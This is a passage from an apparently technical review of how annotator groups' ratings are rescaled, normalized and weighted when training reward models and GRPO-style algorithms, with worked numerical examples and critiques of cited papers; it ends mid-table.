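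A developer could apply the same idea to the lawyers and journalists. If the lawyers rate a set of anchors from 2 to 4 and the journalists rate the same anchors from 1 to 5, the lawyers appear to use half as many points per unit of feeling, and the developer can correct for this habit by doubling the distance of their ratings from the midpoint. If both groups rate the anchors from 1 to 5, the lawyers' narrower range on other responses is not a habit, and the developer should leave their ratings alone. Unlike z-scoring, this method estimates $h$ separately and keeps the differences in $u$.

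The method assumes that everyone considers the differences between the anchors equally large. If the lawyers care less than the journalists about those differences, their mild preferences will again look like a habit of using a narrow range of scores. Asking raters to describe the anchors, for example by rating how formal each response is, reduces this risk because they aren't reporting what they like.

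Using descriptive anchors also assumes that people use the scale the same way when describing a response as when saying how much they like it. This has some support from He and van de Vijver, who found similar national patterns for factual and attitudinal questions. However, *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys* (2009) tentatively found that response styles are more likely on topics of high personal relevance. If so, a correction measured on neutral anchors could be too small for the topics a group cares about most.

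### Written explanations

Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. For *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected about 12,600 judgments of answers to questions about news articles. Crowdworkers chose one of four labels, from "complete" to "missing all", and explained their choice. GPT-4 then used a written rubric to convert each label and explanation into a score from 0 to 100. For example, the rubric deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part of the answer.

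To test the method, three experts applied the same rubric to 145 judgments. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' mean score by an average of 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 for a fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0. Without the rubric, GPT-4's error rose to 12.9. Its improvement over the fixed conversion came mainly from answers labeled as missing minor information. The fixed conversion was slightly more accurate for answers labeled as missing major information, on which the experts often disagreed with one another.

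Rescaling hardly changed agreement between annotators, with an average rank correlation of 0.33 before and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues regard this as a success because they wanted to adjust for different uses of the scale without removing real disagreement. However, they did not rescale the labels at either end of the scale, so the method as tested does not correct for annotators who choose those labels too readily.

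The method assumes that there is a correct answer and that annotators can identify it. That assumption is reasonable when they are judging whether an answer omits something from an article. It is harder to defend when one group finds a response disrespectful and another doesn't, because there is no article to consult about how many points to deduct for disrespect. Whoever writes the rubric then decides how intense each complaint is. The method also depends on annotators writing their explanations with similar force, but an annotator who avoids the ends of a rating scale may write mild explanations too.

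### Normalizing each rater

Developers can also normalize ratings one annotator at a time, as Riley and colleagues did with their translators' penalty scores. Besides z-scoring, they tried multiplying each rater's scores by a constant that gave all raters the same average. This is possible because every rater gives an error-free translation a score of zero, whereas reward models have no common zero point.

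Riley and colleagues judged the methods by stability, the chance that a repeated study would preserve every significant difference the first study found between translation systems. Z-scoring helped most when a few raters did most of the rating, or when different raters scored different systems' translations of the same document. It generally helped less when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a document, since that rater's harshness then affected every system. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that making a ranking more stable could also move it away from the true one.

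Equalizing the raters makes sense if the developer trusts them equally and they are all measuring the same thing. Professional translators come close to this, because they apply shared guidelines to the same kind of error. Annotator groups may differ in what they value and how much they care, so a difference in the spread of their scores could reflect a real difference between them. Equalizing is also harder with data like Ali and colleagues', where each person gave only five ratings per quality, too few for a reliable standard deviation.

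Even with enough ratings, normalizing each annotator's ratings doesn't give every group the same range. Suppose many annotators in a group rate the same responses, and the average correlation between their z-scored ratings is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the group's average score is then about $\sqrt{\rho}$, so disagreement compresses the group's scores, as it does in a Bradley-Terry model. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.33 among conservatives and 0.44 among Black participants. If the average correlations equaled these values, the standard deviations would be 0.57 and 0.66. Z-scoring the group averages as well would then stretch the conservatives' scores more, because they agree less with one another.

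## Noisy labels and little data

Random mistakes by annotators also reduce the spread of a group's scores, however strongly its members feel. When a group has little data, the spread can be too small or too large. Normalization corrects the spread in both cases but leaves the errors in the scores, and it can give those errors more weight.

### How mistakes compress fitted scores

Take a group in which 90% of members prefer response A to response B. If annotators record the wrong choice 20% of the time, A's recorded share consists of 80% of the people who prefer A plus 20% of those who prefer B:

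$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The Bradley-Terry gap falls from $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ to $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$. In general, a mistake rate of $\varepsilon$ turns a true gap of $\Delta$ into a recorded share of $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

| True gap | True share for A | Recorded share for A | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as a fraction of the true gap |
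|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 74% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 | 0.33 |

Large gaps shrink more than small ones. No fitted gap can exceed $\ln 4$, about 1.39, because even a unanimous preference appears as 80%. Dividing all of a group's scores by one number therefore can't fully undo the compression.

The mistakes also make the gaps inconsistent with each other. If A is 2.20 points above B and B is 2.20 above C, then A is 4.39 above C. The mistakes shrink these gaps to 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and no single set of scores reproduces all three. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit places neighboring responses 0.82 points apart, 37% of the true distance.

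Normalization can remove the effect of inattention. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true gap multiplied by the annotator's attention, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. If attention is equally low for every comparison and there is no default tendency, all the gaps shrink by the same factor, and normalization cancels that factor.

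Uneven attention can change the order of the responses, which rescaling cannot correct. Xing constructs such a case, and a simple version uses three responses. A beats B 52% of the time and C 55% of the time. B beats C 80% of the time, because C's flaw is easy to spot only when C appears next to B. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, so B comes first even though A beats each of the others more than half the time.

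Xing also analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. The votes contained cyclic inconsistencies larger than sampling noise would produce, so no single set of scores fits them. Inattention is one possible cause, and differences in taste between voters are another.

### Which group loses weight

Suppose a second group with equal nominal weight labels carefully and prefers B to A by the same true gap of 2.20. On raw scores, the careful group's gap is 2.20 and the noisy group's is 1.05, so the weighted sum selects B. Min-max normalization over the two responses restores the tie implied by the equal true gaps.

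Under the max-min rule, noise can instead help the group that makes the mistakes. Suppose the policy can mix the two responses and there is no KL penalty. With accurate labels, it produces each response half the time. With the noisy labels, the result depends on the zero point:

- If each group's scores start from its worst response, the noisy group appears to gain less from A than it really does. It therefore counts as worse off, and A's share rises to 68%.
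- If scores start from each group's best response, as they nearly do under MPO's offset when $\beta$ is small, the noisy group appears to lose less from B. A's share falls to 32%.

Restoring the noisy group's scale brings both shares back to 50% but increases the error in that group's estimates. With 50 comparisons per group, the careful group's gap of 2.20 has a standard error of about 0.47. The noisy group's gap of 1.05 has a standard error of 0.32, but stretching the gap to 2.20 raises the error to 0.68. The noisy group therefore needs about twice as many comparisons to match the careful group's precision.

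Noisy labels and small samples are most likely to produce the wrong majority when a group is closely divided. If 60% of members prefer A, a majority of 51 careful labels will favor B about 7% of the time. If 20% of the labels are mistakes, this rises to 19%. Rescaling stretches wrong majorities as well as right ones. In Xing's model, the number of labels needed to find the better response grows with the inverse square of attention, so halving attention quadruples the number needed.

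### When errors widen the measured spread

The rescaling above used the true gap, which a developer doesn't know. In practice the divisor comes from the fitted scores, and they include random estimation errors as well as the group's preferences. If the errors are independent of the true scores, the two variances add up, and the part of the z-scores that reflects true preferences has a standard deviation of

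$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}}$$

If a group's scores have a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, their measured variance is 4. Z-scoring divides the scores by their standard deviation, 2, which halves the true signal. A group with the same preferences but no error in its scores would keep all of its signal.

The removal test doesn't detect this loss, because removing the poorly estimated group's scores may change the trained policy as much as removing any other group's. Its z-scores have the same spread as the other groups', but three quarters of their variance is error, so much of the group's influence is unrelated to what its members want.

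Min-max normalization can do more damage than z-scoring because it depends on the most extreme errors. If a group's true scores are 1 for half of a hundred responses and −1 for the other half, and the errors are normally distributed with variance 3, the measured range is typically about 10 instead of 2. This shrinks the gap between a good response and a bad one to a fifth of its proper size, while z-scoring shrinks it to half.

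A developer who knew the two variances could choose a different multiplier. The table shows four options for variances of 1 and 3. The last column gives the average squared distance from the group's true scores.

| Multiplier for the measured scores | Standard deviation from preferences | Standard deviation from errors | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (restores the true signal) | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
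| 0.5 (z-scoring) | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.25 (most accurate) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 (ignores the group) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By this measure, z-scoring is no more accurate than ignoring the group. The most accurate multiplier gives the group less weight than z-scoring does, and giving its preferences their full weight introduces the most error. Weighting preferences equally therefore conflicts with scoring accurately, and only more or better data can improve both.

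A developer can estimate the two variances by training two models on separate halves of the group's annotators. The covariance of the models' scores roughly measures the true signal, although any error that both models share will count as preference.

Labeling mistakes and estimation errors usually occur together. When reward gaps are small, a 20% mistake rate multiplies the true signal by 0.6 but hardly changes the estimation error. If a careful group has a true variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, z-scoring leaves it with a signal of 0.82. A group with the same preferences and amount of data but a 20% mistake rate is left with 0.65, or 79% of the careful group's signal. Without normalization, the second group would have 60% of the careful group's signal, so z-scoring restores about half of the lost weight.

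### Why little data can shrink or inflate scores

Developers often regularize a reward model by penalizing large scores, which keeps weak evidence from producing extreme scores. Suppose the training loss for two responses, A and B, includes a penalty of $\Delta^2/2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their scores, and 90% of the recorded choices favor A. The fitted gap is 1.24 with 10 comparisons, 1.99 with 100 and 2.17 with 1,000, because the same penalty has less effect when there is more data. A small group therefore gets compressed scores even if its annotators never make a mistake.

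Without a penalty, a small dataset tends to have the opposite effect. If the true preference for A is 90%, there is a 35% chance that the first 10 choices all favor A. If they all do, the fitted gap keeps growing until training stops. The same can happen across a whole dataset if annotators compare each pair of responses only once, because every pair then has a unanimous result, and a network that memorizes the results will keep widening the gaps.

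Two developers could therefore train on the same small dataset and get very different score ranges. In a sum of raw scores, the small group would have almost no influence in one case and might dominate in the other. Normalization removes this arbitrary difference in range, which is a good reason to use it.

Normalization also undoes the shrinkage that regularization applies to the scores of groups with little data. After z-scoring, a group with 20 comparisons gets the same spread as one with 20,000, even though the smaller group's scores may be mostly error. A developer who wants to keep the shrinkage has to apply it after normalizing, as with nominal weights.

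### How small a minority can be

Experiments with simulated annotators show how a group's share of the data affects training. Chakraborty and colleagues began with IMDb movie reviews, using comparisons of which 80% favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. A small language model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. Training with separate reward models and the max-min rule produced reviews that were both positive and short.

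In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played the annotators, and the researchers varied the ratio of users in the two groups. They measured how often a single pooled reward model predicted each group's choices correctly:

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

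Even at a ratio of 2:1, the pooled model did slightly worse than chance for the minority. The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's. On one of three pairs of groups, the model trained with max-min won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. The model trained on pooled data at a ratio of 10:1 won 55% and 45%, respectively. The other two pairs gave similar results, although each test used only 50 prompts.

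These results favor separate reward models, but they don't show that such models work for a small minority. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the separate models on equal numbers of users from each group, so neither model was short of data.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie-review setup with different minority shares and found that max-min training served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data fell. The minority's results roughly matched the majority's only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data.

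That threshold probably doesn't apply to other datasets. The error in a separately trained reward model depends mainly on how many comparisons the group supplies, and 1% of a very large dataset may contain more comparisons than 20% of a small one. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between a minority model that ranks responses badly and one whose scores have the wrong scale or zero point. Either problem could distort the result of the max-min rule.

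Their remedy is to learn part of the reward model from everyone's data, as Zhong and colleagues also do. A shared layer computes $K$ traits from each response, and each group's score is a weighted average of the traits:

$$r_g(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{gk}\, t_k(x,y), \qquad w_{gk}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{gk}=1$$

A minority's own data then have to determine only its weights. The constraint on the weights also limits how much groups can differ in scale, since no group's scores can have a larger standard deviation than the most variable trait. Scales can still differ, because a group that averages several unrelated traits will have a narrower spread than one that puts all its weight on a single trait.

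Mukherjee and colleagues support this design with error bounds. With separate models, the bound on group $g$'s error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_g}$, where $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from that group. With the shared layer, they claim it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for every group, where $N$ counts everyone's comparisons. This can't be right in general, because a group that supplied no comparisons would get the same guarantee as the rest. The proof treats the groups' errors as a single error common to all groups. Sharing data may still help a great deal, but a group's weights remain uncertain if it supplies little data.

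The main experiments covered movie reviews and school math problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted short text, and the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment but also about length. For the math problems, both groups gave 20% weight to correct answers. The majority put the rest of the weight on brevity, and the minority put it on detailed, step-by-step reasoning. Formulas and classifiers generated all the preferences. The table gives the minority's average score after max-min training.

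| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Math, separate models | Math, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | **0.687** | 0.239 | **0.310** |
| 5% | 0.628 | **0.690** | 0.137 | **0.288** |
| 10% | 0.647 | **0.706** | 0.194 | **0.293** |
| 15% | – | – | **0.317** | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | **0.725** | **0.296** | 0.270 |
| Trained on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

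The shared layer helped the minority in both tasks when the minority supplied 10% or less of the data. When it supplied 15% or 20% of the math data, separate models did better for it, perhaps because it then had enough data for its own model and the shared traits restricted it. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the higher minority scores to a loss for the majority, but at 15% the majority also scored slightly higher with separate models, 0.538 against 0.530.

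With separate models, the minority's math score was higher at a share of 1% than at 5% or 10%. More data should not make a model worse, so some of these differences may reflect variation between training runs.

A third experiment used simulated preferences about an assistant's replies. The majority cared mostly about harmlessness and had the lower average score, so the max-min rule should have helped this group. With a 1% minority, the shared layer raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. This result is worse under the max-min rule because the lowest group score fell.

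### When people score different responses

Besides a group's small share of the data, another problem arises when people score different items, because each person's range of scores then depends on which items they saw. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) study voters who agree completely but use different scales and score only some of the items. They call a rule sparsely unanimous if it recovers the shared scores, up to a shift and a stretch, whenever enough voters score each item and every two voters have enough overlap. To have enough overlap, two voters must both have scored at least one pair of items, and each voter must have given the two items different scores.

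In their example, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score the first three items, giving each 1 less than its true score. The other half score the last three, giving each twice its true score plus 2.

| Item | True score | First half's scores | Second half's scores | Average after min-max | Average after z-scoring | Average after joint scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
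| 1 | −2 | −3 | – | 0 | −1.07 | −0.17 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.17 | −0.80 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 6 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.17 |

The true gaps between neighboring items are in the ratio 1:2:1. Normalizing each voter's scores separately and then averaging gives 1:4:1 with min-max normalization and 1:6:1 with z-scoring. Min-max normalization sets item 2 to 0 for the second half of the voters because it is the worst item they saw, and sets item 3 to 1 for the first half because it is the best item they saw. Both methods exaggerate the gap between the middle items, although no voters disagree about it.

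Normalization can also put items in the wrong order. Suppose five items have true scores of 0, 1, 5, 6 and 10. Half the voters score the items worth 0, 1 and 5, and the other half score those worth 0, 1, 6 and 10. After min-max normalization, the item worth 5 gets 1, while the item worth 6 gets only 0.6.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable rule is sparsely unanimous if it normalizes each voter's scores independently, as min-max normalization and z-scoring do. The theorem also assumes that the rule combines the scores for each item separately, for example with a mean or median, and treats all voters and all items alike.

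The proof uses a long list of items in which item n is worth n points. Every voter scores items 1 and 2 and one other item. Min-max normalization turns the scores of a voter who sees item 3 into 0, ½ and 1, and those of a voter who sees item 100 into 0, 1/99 and 1. Items 3 and 100 both get a 1, even though the voters agree that they differ by 97 points. As the numbers of items and voters grow, the correlation between the combined scores and the true ones falls to zero.

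Recovering the true scores requires comparing voters with one another. Allouah and colleagues do this with an algorithm called Mehestan:

1. It applies min-max normalization to each voter's scores.
2. For every pair of voters, it finds the items both have scored and computes the ratio of their score gaps. Each voter's scale is an average of these ratios.
3. It compares the rescaled scores on shared items in the same way to find a shift for each voter.
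4. It combines the adjusted scores for each item.

The full algorithm uses special averages and medians that limit any one voter's effect, but ordinary means are enough to follow the example. After min-max normalization, both halves put a gap of ⅔ between items 2 and 3, so neither needs more stretching. The first half's scores for these items are ⅓ higher than the second half's. Mehestan lowers the first half's scores by ⅙ and raises the second half's by ⅙, which restores the ratio of 1:2:1.

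The scores in the five-item example also need rescaling. The items worth 0 and 1 are 0.2 apart in the first half and 0.1 apart in the second. Averaging the ratios multiplies the first half's scores by 0.75 and the second half's by 1.5. The item worth 5 then gets 0.75 and the item worth 6 gets 0.9, which restores the correct order.

In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, Mehestan recovered the true scores once voters had scored enough items, while min-max normalization followed by a median did not, even with more data. But when voters scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than the simpler method, because too few voters had items in common.

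With group reward models, a developer can partly solve this problem by measuring every group over the same reference responses, since each model can score any response. But if a group never judged a certain kind of response, its model has to extrapolate, which introduces estimation error. The theorem applies more directly to ratings within a group, where a developer might z-score each annotator's ratings before averaging them.

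Joint scaling also has the same weakness as anchor items, because it assumes that the shared items matter equally to every group.

### Down-weighting inconsistent annotators

Instead of rescaling a noisy group's scores, a developer can reduce the weight of its least reliable members before fitting the reward model. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, estimate a precision $\gamma_u$ for each annotator $u$ together with the items' scores:

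$$P_u(i \succ j) = F\big(\gamma_u\,(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

Here $F$ converts a gap into a probability, as $\sigma$ does in the Bradley-Terry model. An annotator with half the precision of another contributes about a quarter as much information with each judgment on a close comparison. Xie and colleagues prove that, when annotators differ in precision and the model is correct, accounting for those differences gives more accurate scores in large samples than treating everyone alike.

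The scores $s_i$ have no annotator index because the method assumes one shared truth. Xie and colleagues intend it for questions such as how difficult a delivery route is, and they exclude tasks about satisfying individual preferences. If annotators have different preferences, the method could ignore a minority's answers. A person who always reverses the consensus gets the lowest precision the model allows, however carefully they answer. Fitting a separate model to each group prevents this between groups, but a minority within a group can still be ignored.

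Filtering out unreliable annotators is a cruder version of the same idea. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that many annotations of value-laden questions don't reflect genuine preferences. It found that inconsistency in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets was systematic and biased in particular directions. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

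Those numbers show that filtering matters, but not that it improves the verdicts. Removing any set of annotators will reverse some close majorities. A developer who filters should therefore compare the result with that of removing the same number of annotators at random.

Filtering out noisy annotators also changes a group's weight. Suppose half of a group's annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other half guess. Together they choose A 70% of the time, which gives a fitted reward gap of 0.85. Removing the guessers raises the gap to 2.20, which multiplies the group's weight in a raw sum by 2.6. If the second half were truly undecided instead of guessing, the same filter would make a group with mixed feelings look like one that strongly favors A.

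### Error or ambivalence

Asking people the same question twice shows whether they are inconsistent, but not why. A person who always prefers A but answers B by mistake 20% of the time gives the same answer twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. So does a person who weakly prefers A and sincerely chooses it 80% of the time. The right correction removes the first person's mistakes, but the second person's inconsistency is evidence of a weak preference.

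Ghafouri and colleagues accept this distinction. They agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They separate such cases from "non-attitudes", which are answers people give without having an opinion, because the task requires an answer. An example is an annotator who gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting, which offers nothing to have a preference about. They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, and improving the questions when people form preferences on the spot.

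Easy comparisons can help separate carelessness from ambivalence. A careless annotator will sometimes choose an incoherent answer over a good one, while an ambivalent annotator will be inconsistent only when the options are close. If the easy comparisons suggest a 20% mistake rate, a developer can correct the group's recorded share directly:

$$\frac{0.74-0.2}{1-2\times 0.2}=0.9$$

This restores the original 90% without removing anyone, but it still increases the sampling error. It assumes that people are as careless on hard comparisons as on easy ones.

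A third possibility is that the responses differ in an important way that is hard to see. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from comparisons where the relevant evidence is hidden. Both can produce choices near 50%, so the choice rate alone doesn't distinguish them. An annotator may pass every easy check and still miss a subtle factual error. More time or better evidence would then help more than a filter. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgments, Xing found that response times carried information that single choices did not about how far apart the options were.

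Consistency doesn't guarantee validity either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently while measuring different things, so a consistency filter would keep both. Clearer instructions would address the ambiguity that causes this.

If a developer filters annotators, normalization can hide how unevenly the filter affects the groups. Suppose the filter removes 40% of one group's annotators and 5% of another's. Z-scoring still gives both groups' reward models the same spread, so the first group keeps its full weight even though only the remaining 60% of its annotators determine its reward model.

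## Normalization inside the training algorithm

Even if a developer has set every group's scale and weight before training, the training algorithm may rescale the rewards again. GRPO and related algorithms normalize rewards within each sampled batch to keep updates stable, and this can change how much influence each annotator group has.

### GRPO's advantage formula

For each prompt, GRPO samples $K$ responses, gives each a reward $R_i$, and computes its advantage:

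$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and advantages further from zero produce larger changes. The "group" in the algorithm's name is the batch of sampled responses, not a group of people.

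*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical argument that subtracting the batch mean makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, provided each response's reward depends only on that response. Dividing by the standard deviation does have a lasting effect, because it gives more weight to prompts on which the rewards are close together.

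GRPO can erase differences between annotator groups in three ways:

- If the developer adds the groups' rewards before normalizing, a group whose scores have a small spread contributes little to the total.
- If different groups score different responses in the same batch, all of them share one mean and one standard deviation.
- If the divisor comes from a single batch, a group's strong preferences on one prompt and its weak preferences on another end up the same size.

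### Decoupled normalization

To illustrate the problem with summed rewards, Liu and colleagues use two pass-or-fail rewards and a batch of two responses. The table restates their example as two groups that each approve or disapprove of a response. It shows the advantage of the response with the higher total, and the other response's advantage is the negative of that number.

| Groups approving of each response | Total rewards | GRPO | GRPO without division | Decoupled normalization |
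|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one | 0, 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| None, both | 0, 2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| One, both | 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

With only two responses, GRPO's division removes everything except which total is higher. Liu and colleagues argue that (0, 2) should produce a stronger signal than (0, 1), because the better response satisfies both rewards. With decoupled normalization, the advantage is

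$$A_i = \sum_g w_g\,\frac{r_g(y_i)-\mathrm{mean}_j\, r_g(y_j)}{\mathrm{std}_j\, r_g(y_j)}$$

Each group's scores become −0.71 and 0.71, and the advantage doubles when the groups agree. The method then standardizes the totals over all prompts in the training batch, which keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards without changing the groups' relative weights.

Decoupling doesn't help when two groups disagree completely. Liu and colleagues consider three responses, where one reward is higher for the first two and the other is higher for the third. Each reward's normalized scores are nonzero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights. The advantages are therefore zero, as in GRPO, although Liu and colleagues write that their method would make them nonzero.

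When the disagreement is less symmetrical, the z-scores again favor the more selective group. Suppose group A approves of the first two of four responses and group B approves only of the third. The raw totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The decoupled advantages are 0.37, 0.37, 0.63 and −1.37, so the response that group B approves of ranks first.

Liu and colleagues tested decoupled normalization on tasks with several rewards rather than several groups of people. In one task, a model learned to call external tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for correct formatting and a reward between −3 and 3 for correct calls. Across five runs, decoupled normalization reached higher values of both rewards than GRPO did. GRPO without division by the standard deviation matched the gains in correctness but failed to learn the format, possibly because the format reward has only a sixth of the other reward's range. When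 all the responses to a prompt are equally correct, the division scales up the remaining differences in format, which otherwise stay small.

Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often concentrates on the easier one regardless of the weights assigned to them. Their remedy is to count the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. With annotator groups, this would mean ignoring one group's opinion of a response unless the response satisfied another group, which would give the second group much stronger priority than a larger weight would.

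### Quantile-based normalization

A sampled batch often contains only a handful of responses, so one unusual score can dominate its z-scores. If a group approves of one response out of eight, that response accounts for half the batch's total absolute advantage. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, replace z-scoring with a method based on quantiles, which works as follows for each reward:

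1. Sort the scores in the batch and compress the gap between each pair of neighbors to $\log\big(1+\text{gap}/(\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}})\big)$. Here $\sigma_{\text{global}}$ is the reward's interquartile range over the whole training batch, and $\beta$ controls the compression.
2. Divide each compressed gap by their sum, and use the results to space the responses along a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Convert each position to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.

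If four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 12, and $\beta\,\sigma_{\text{global}}$ equals 1, the largest gap makes up 83% of the original range and 63% of the compressed range. A method that used only the ranking would space the responses evenly, so each gap would make up 33%.

Because the second step divides by the sum of the gaps, the best and worst responses end up the same distance apart for every group. A group that barely distinguishes between the responses gets the same range as a group with strong preferences, as under min-max normalization. If a group only approves or disapproves, the gap between approved and disapproved responses is also the same however many it approves of, so selective groups lose the extra weight that z-scoring gives them.

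Bai and colleagues then whiten the rewards to correct for correlation before adding them up. Suppose two of three groups have scores with correlation $\rho$, and the third group's scores are uncorrelated with theirs. The first two groups each get a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, while the third gets 1. As the first two groups approach complete agreement, their weights approach 0.71 each, so together they count as about 1.4 groups. This is a milder version of Beauducel and Kock's correction, and the same objection applies. If $\rho$ is −0.8, the two opposed groups each get a weight of 2.24, which magnifies the few points on which they agree.

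Bai and colleagues used the full method to train LongCat-Flash, a large language model. The rewards covered qualities such as correctness, length and writing quality, and none represented a group of people. The researchers report better instruction following and writing, with broadly competitive results on reasoning and coding.

### One baseline for several groups

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, from researchers at Apple, focuses on the case where groups share a baseline. In its example, a majority's rewards average 0.8 and a minority's average 0.3. If the majority scores 80% of the responses in a batch, the batch mean is 0.7. A response that the minority scores 0.5 then gets a negative advantage, even though it is well above that group's average. A response that the majority scores 0.75 is slightly below its group's average but gets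 a positive advantage.

If which group scores a response does not depend on the response, the classical argument still applies, and the shared mean does not systematically bias training against the minority. Responses scored by the minority mostly get negative advantages, but the better ones get smaller penalties, so the average update still favors them. The shared mean mainly adds noise, which slows learning and probably hurts small groups most because they have fewer samples to average it out.

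Dividing all groups' rewards by a shared standard deviation has a more lasting effect, because a group with compressed scores keeps its low weight.

### Personalized GRPO

In Apple's method, Personalized GRPO (P-GRPO), the advantage of a response whose reward comes from preference group $p$ is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards recorded for that group during training. The algorithm updates both statistics with each new reward, so it doesn't have to store the old ones. While a group has too few rewards for a stable estimate, the algorithm uses the batch's statistics instead.

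The aim is to personalize responses rather than compromise between groups. The model sees a description of the user along with the prompt, so it can answer differently for different users. Groups therefore don't compete over a single response, but they still compete over updates to the network they share.

The paper relates the two advantages by a formula in which $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled batch:

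$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_p}\,A_i + \frac{\mu_B-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

The first term replaces the batch's divisor with the group's. The paper calls the second term a bias correction, but it is the same for every response in the batch, so in a large batch it hardly changes the average direction of the update.

P-GRPO therefore differs from GRPO mainly in scaling each group's rewards once for all prompts instead of separately for each prompt. In the earlier example, this change gave nurses more say about burns and programmers more say about code.

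Like other global statistics, $\sigma_p$ also has the weakness of including differences between prompts. Suppose half of a group's prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.3 within each prompt but 0.5 over the whole history, so the group's weight is 40% lower than if the divisor measured only differences within prompts. With pass-or-fail rewards, the extra spread at least reflects the prompts' difficulty, whereas with Bradley-Terry scores it can come from arbitrary constants.

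Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, describe a related method that partly avoids this problem. It keeps a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ for each user and computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\max\big(\mu_B,\; m_u-\gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big)}{\sqrt{v_u}+\epsilon}$$

The baseline is normally the batch mean, which cancels any constant in the prompt's scores. The user's history only sets a floor for the baseline, so a batch that is unusually bad by that user's standards gets mostly negative advantages. With reward models, the floor would still depend on the arbitrary constants. Zhang and colleagues also normalize a separate reward for general task quality and add it with its own weight. Their framework outperformed other methods on three benchmarks for personalized assistants, but it also includes a new reward model and a memory system, so the results don't show how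 much the normalization contributed.

### Testing the pass-rate argument

The P-GRPO paper supports its method with a calculation about three groups whose responses pass with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. In a large batch with pass rate $\rho$, GRPO gives a passing response an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ and a failing one $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$, so the average absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. The paper concludes that GRPO's normalization suppresses groups with very high or very low pass rates, and that P-GRPO corrects this.

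The same calculation without the division gives $2\rho(1-\rho)$:

| Pass rate | Without division | GRPO | P-GRPO, same pass rate on every prompt |
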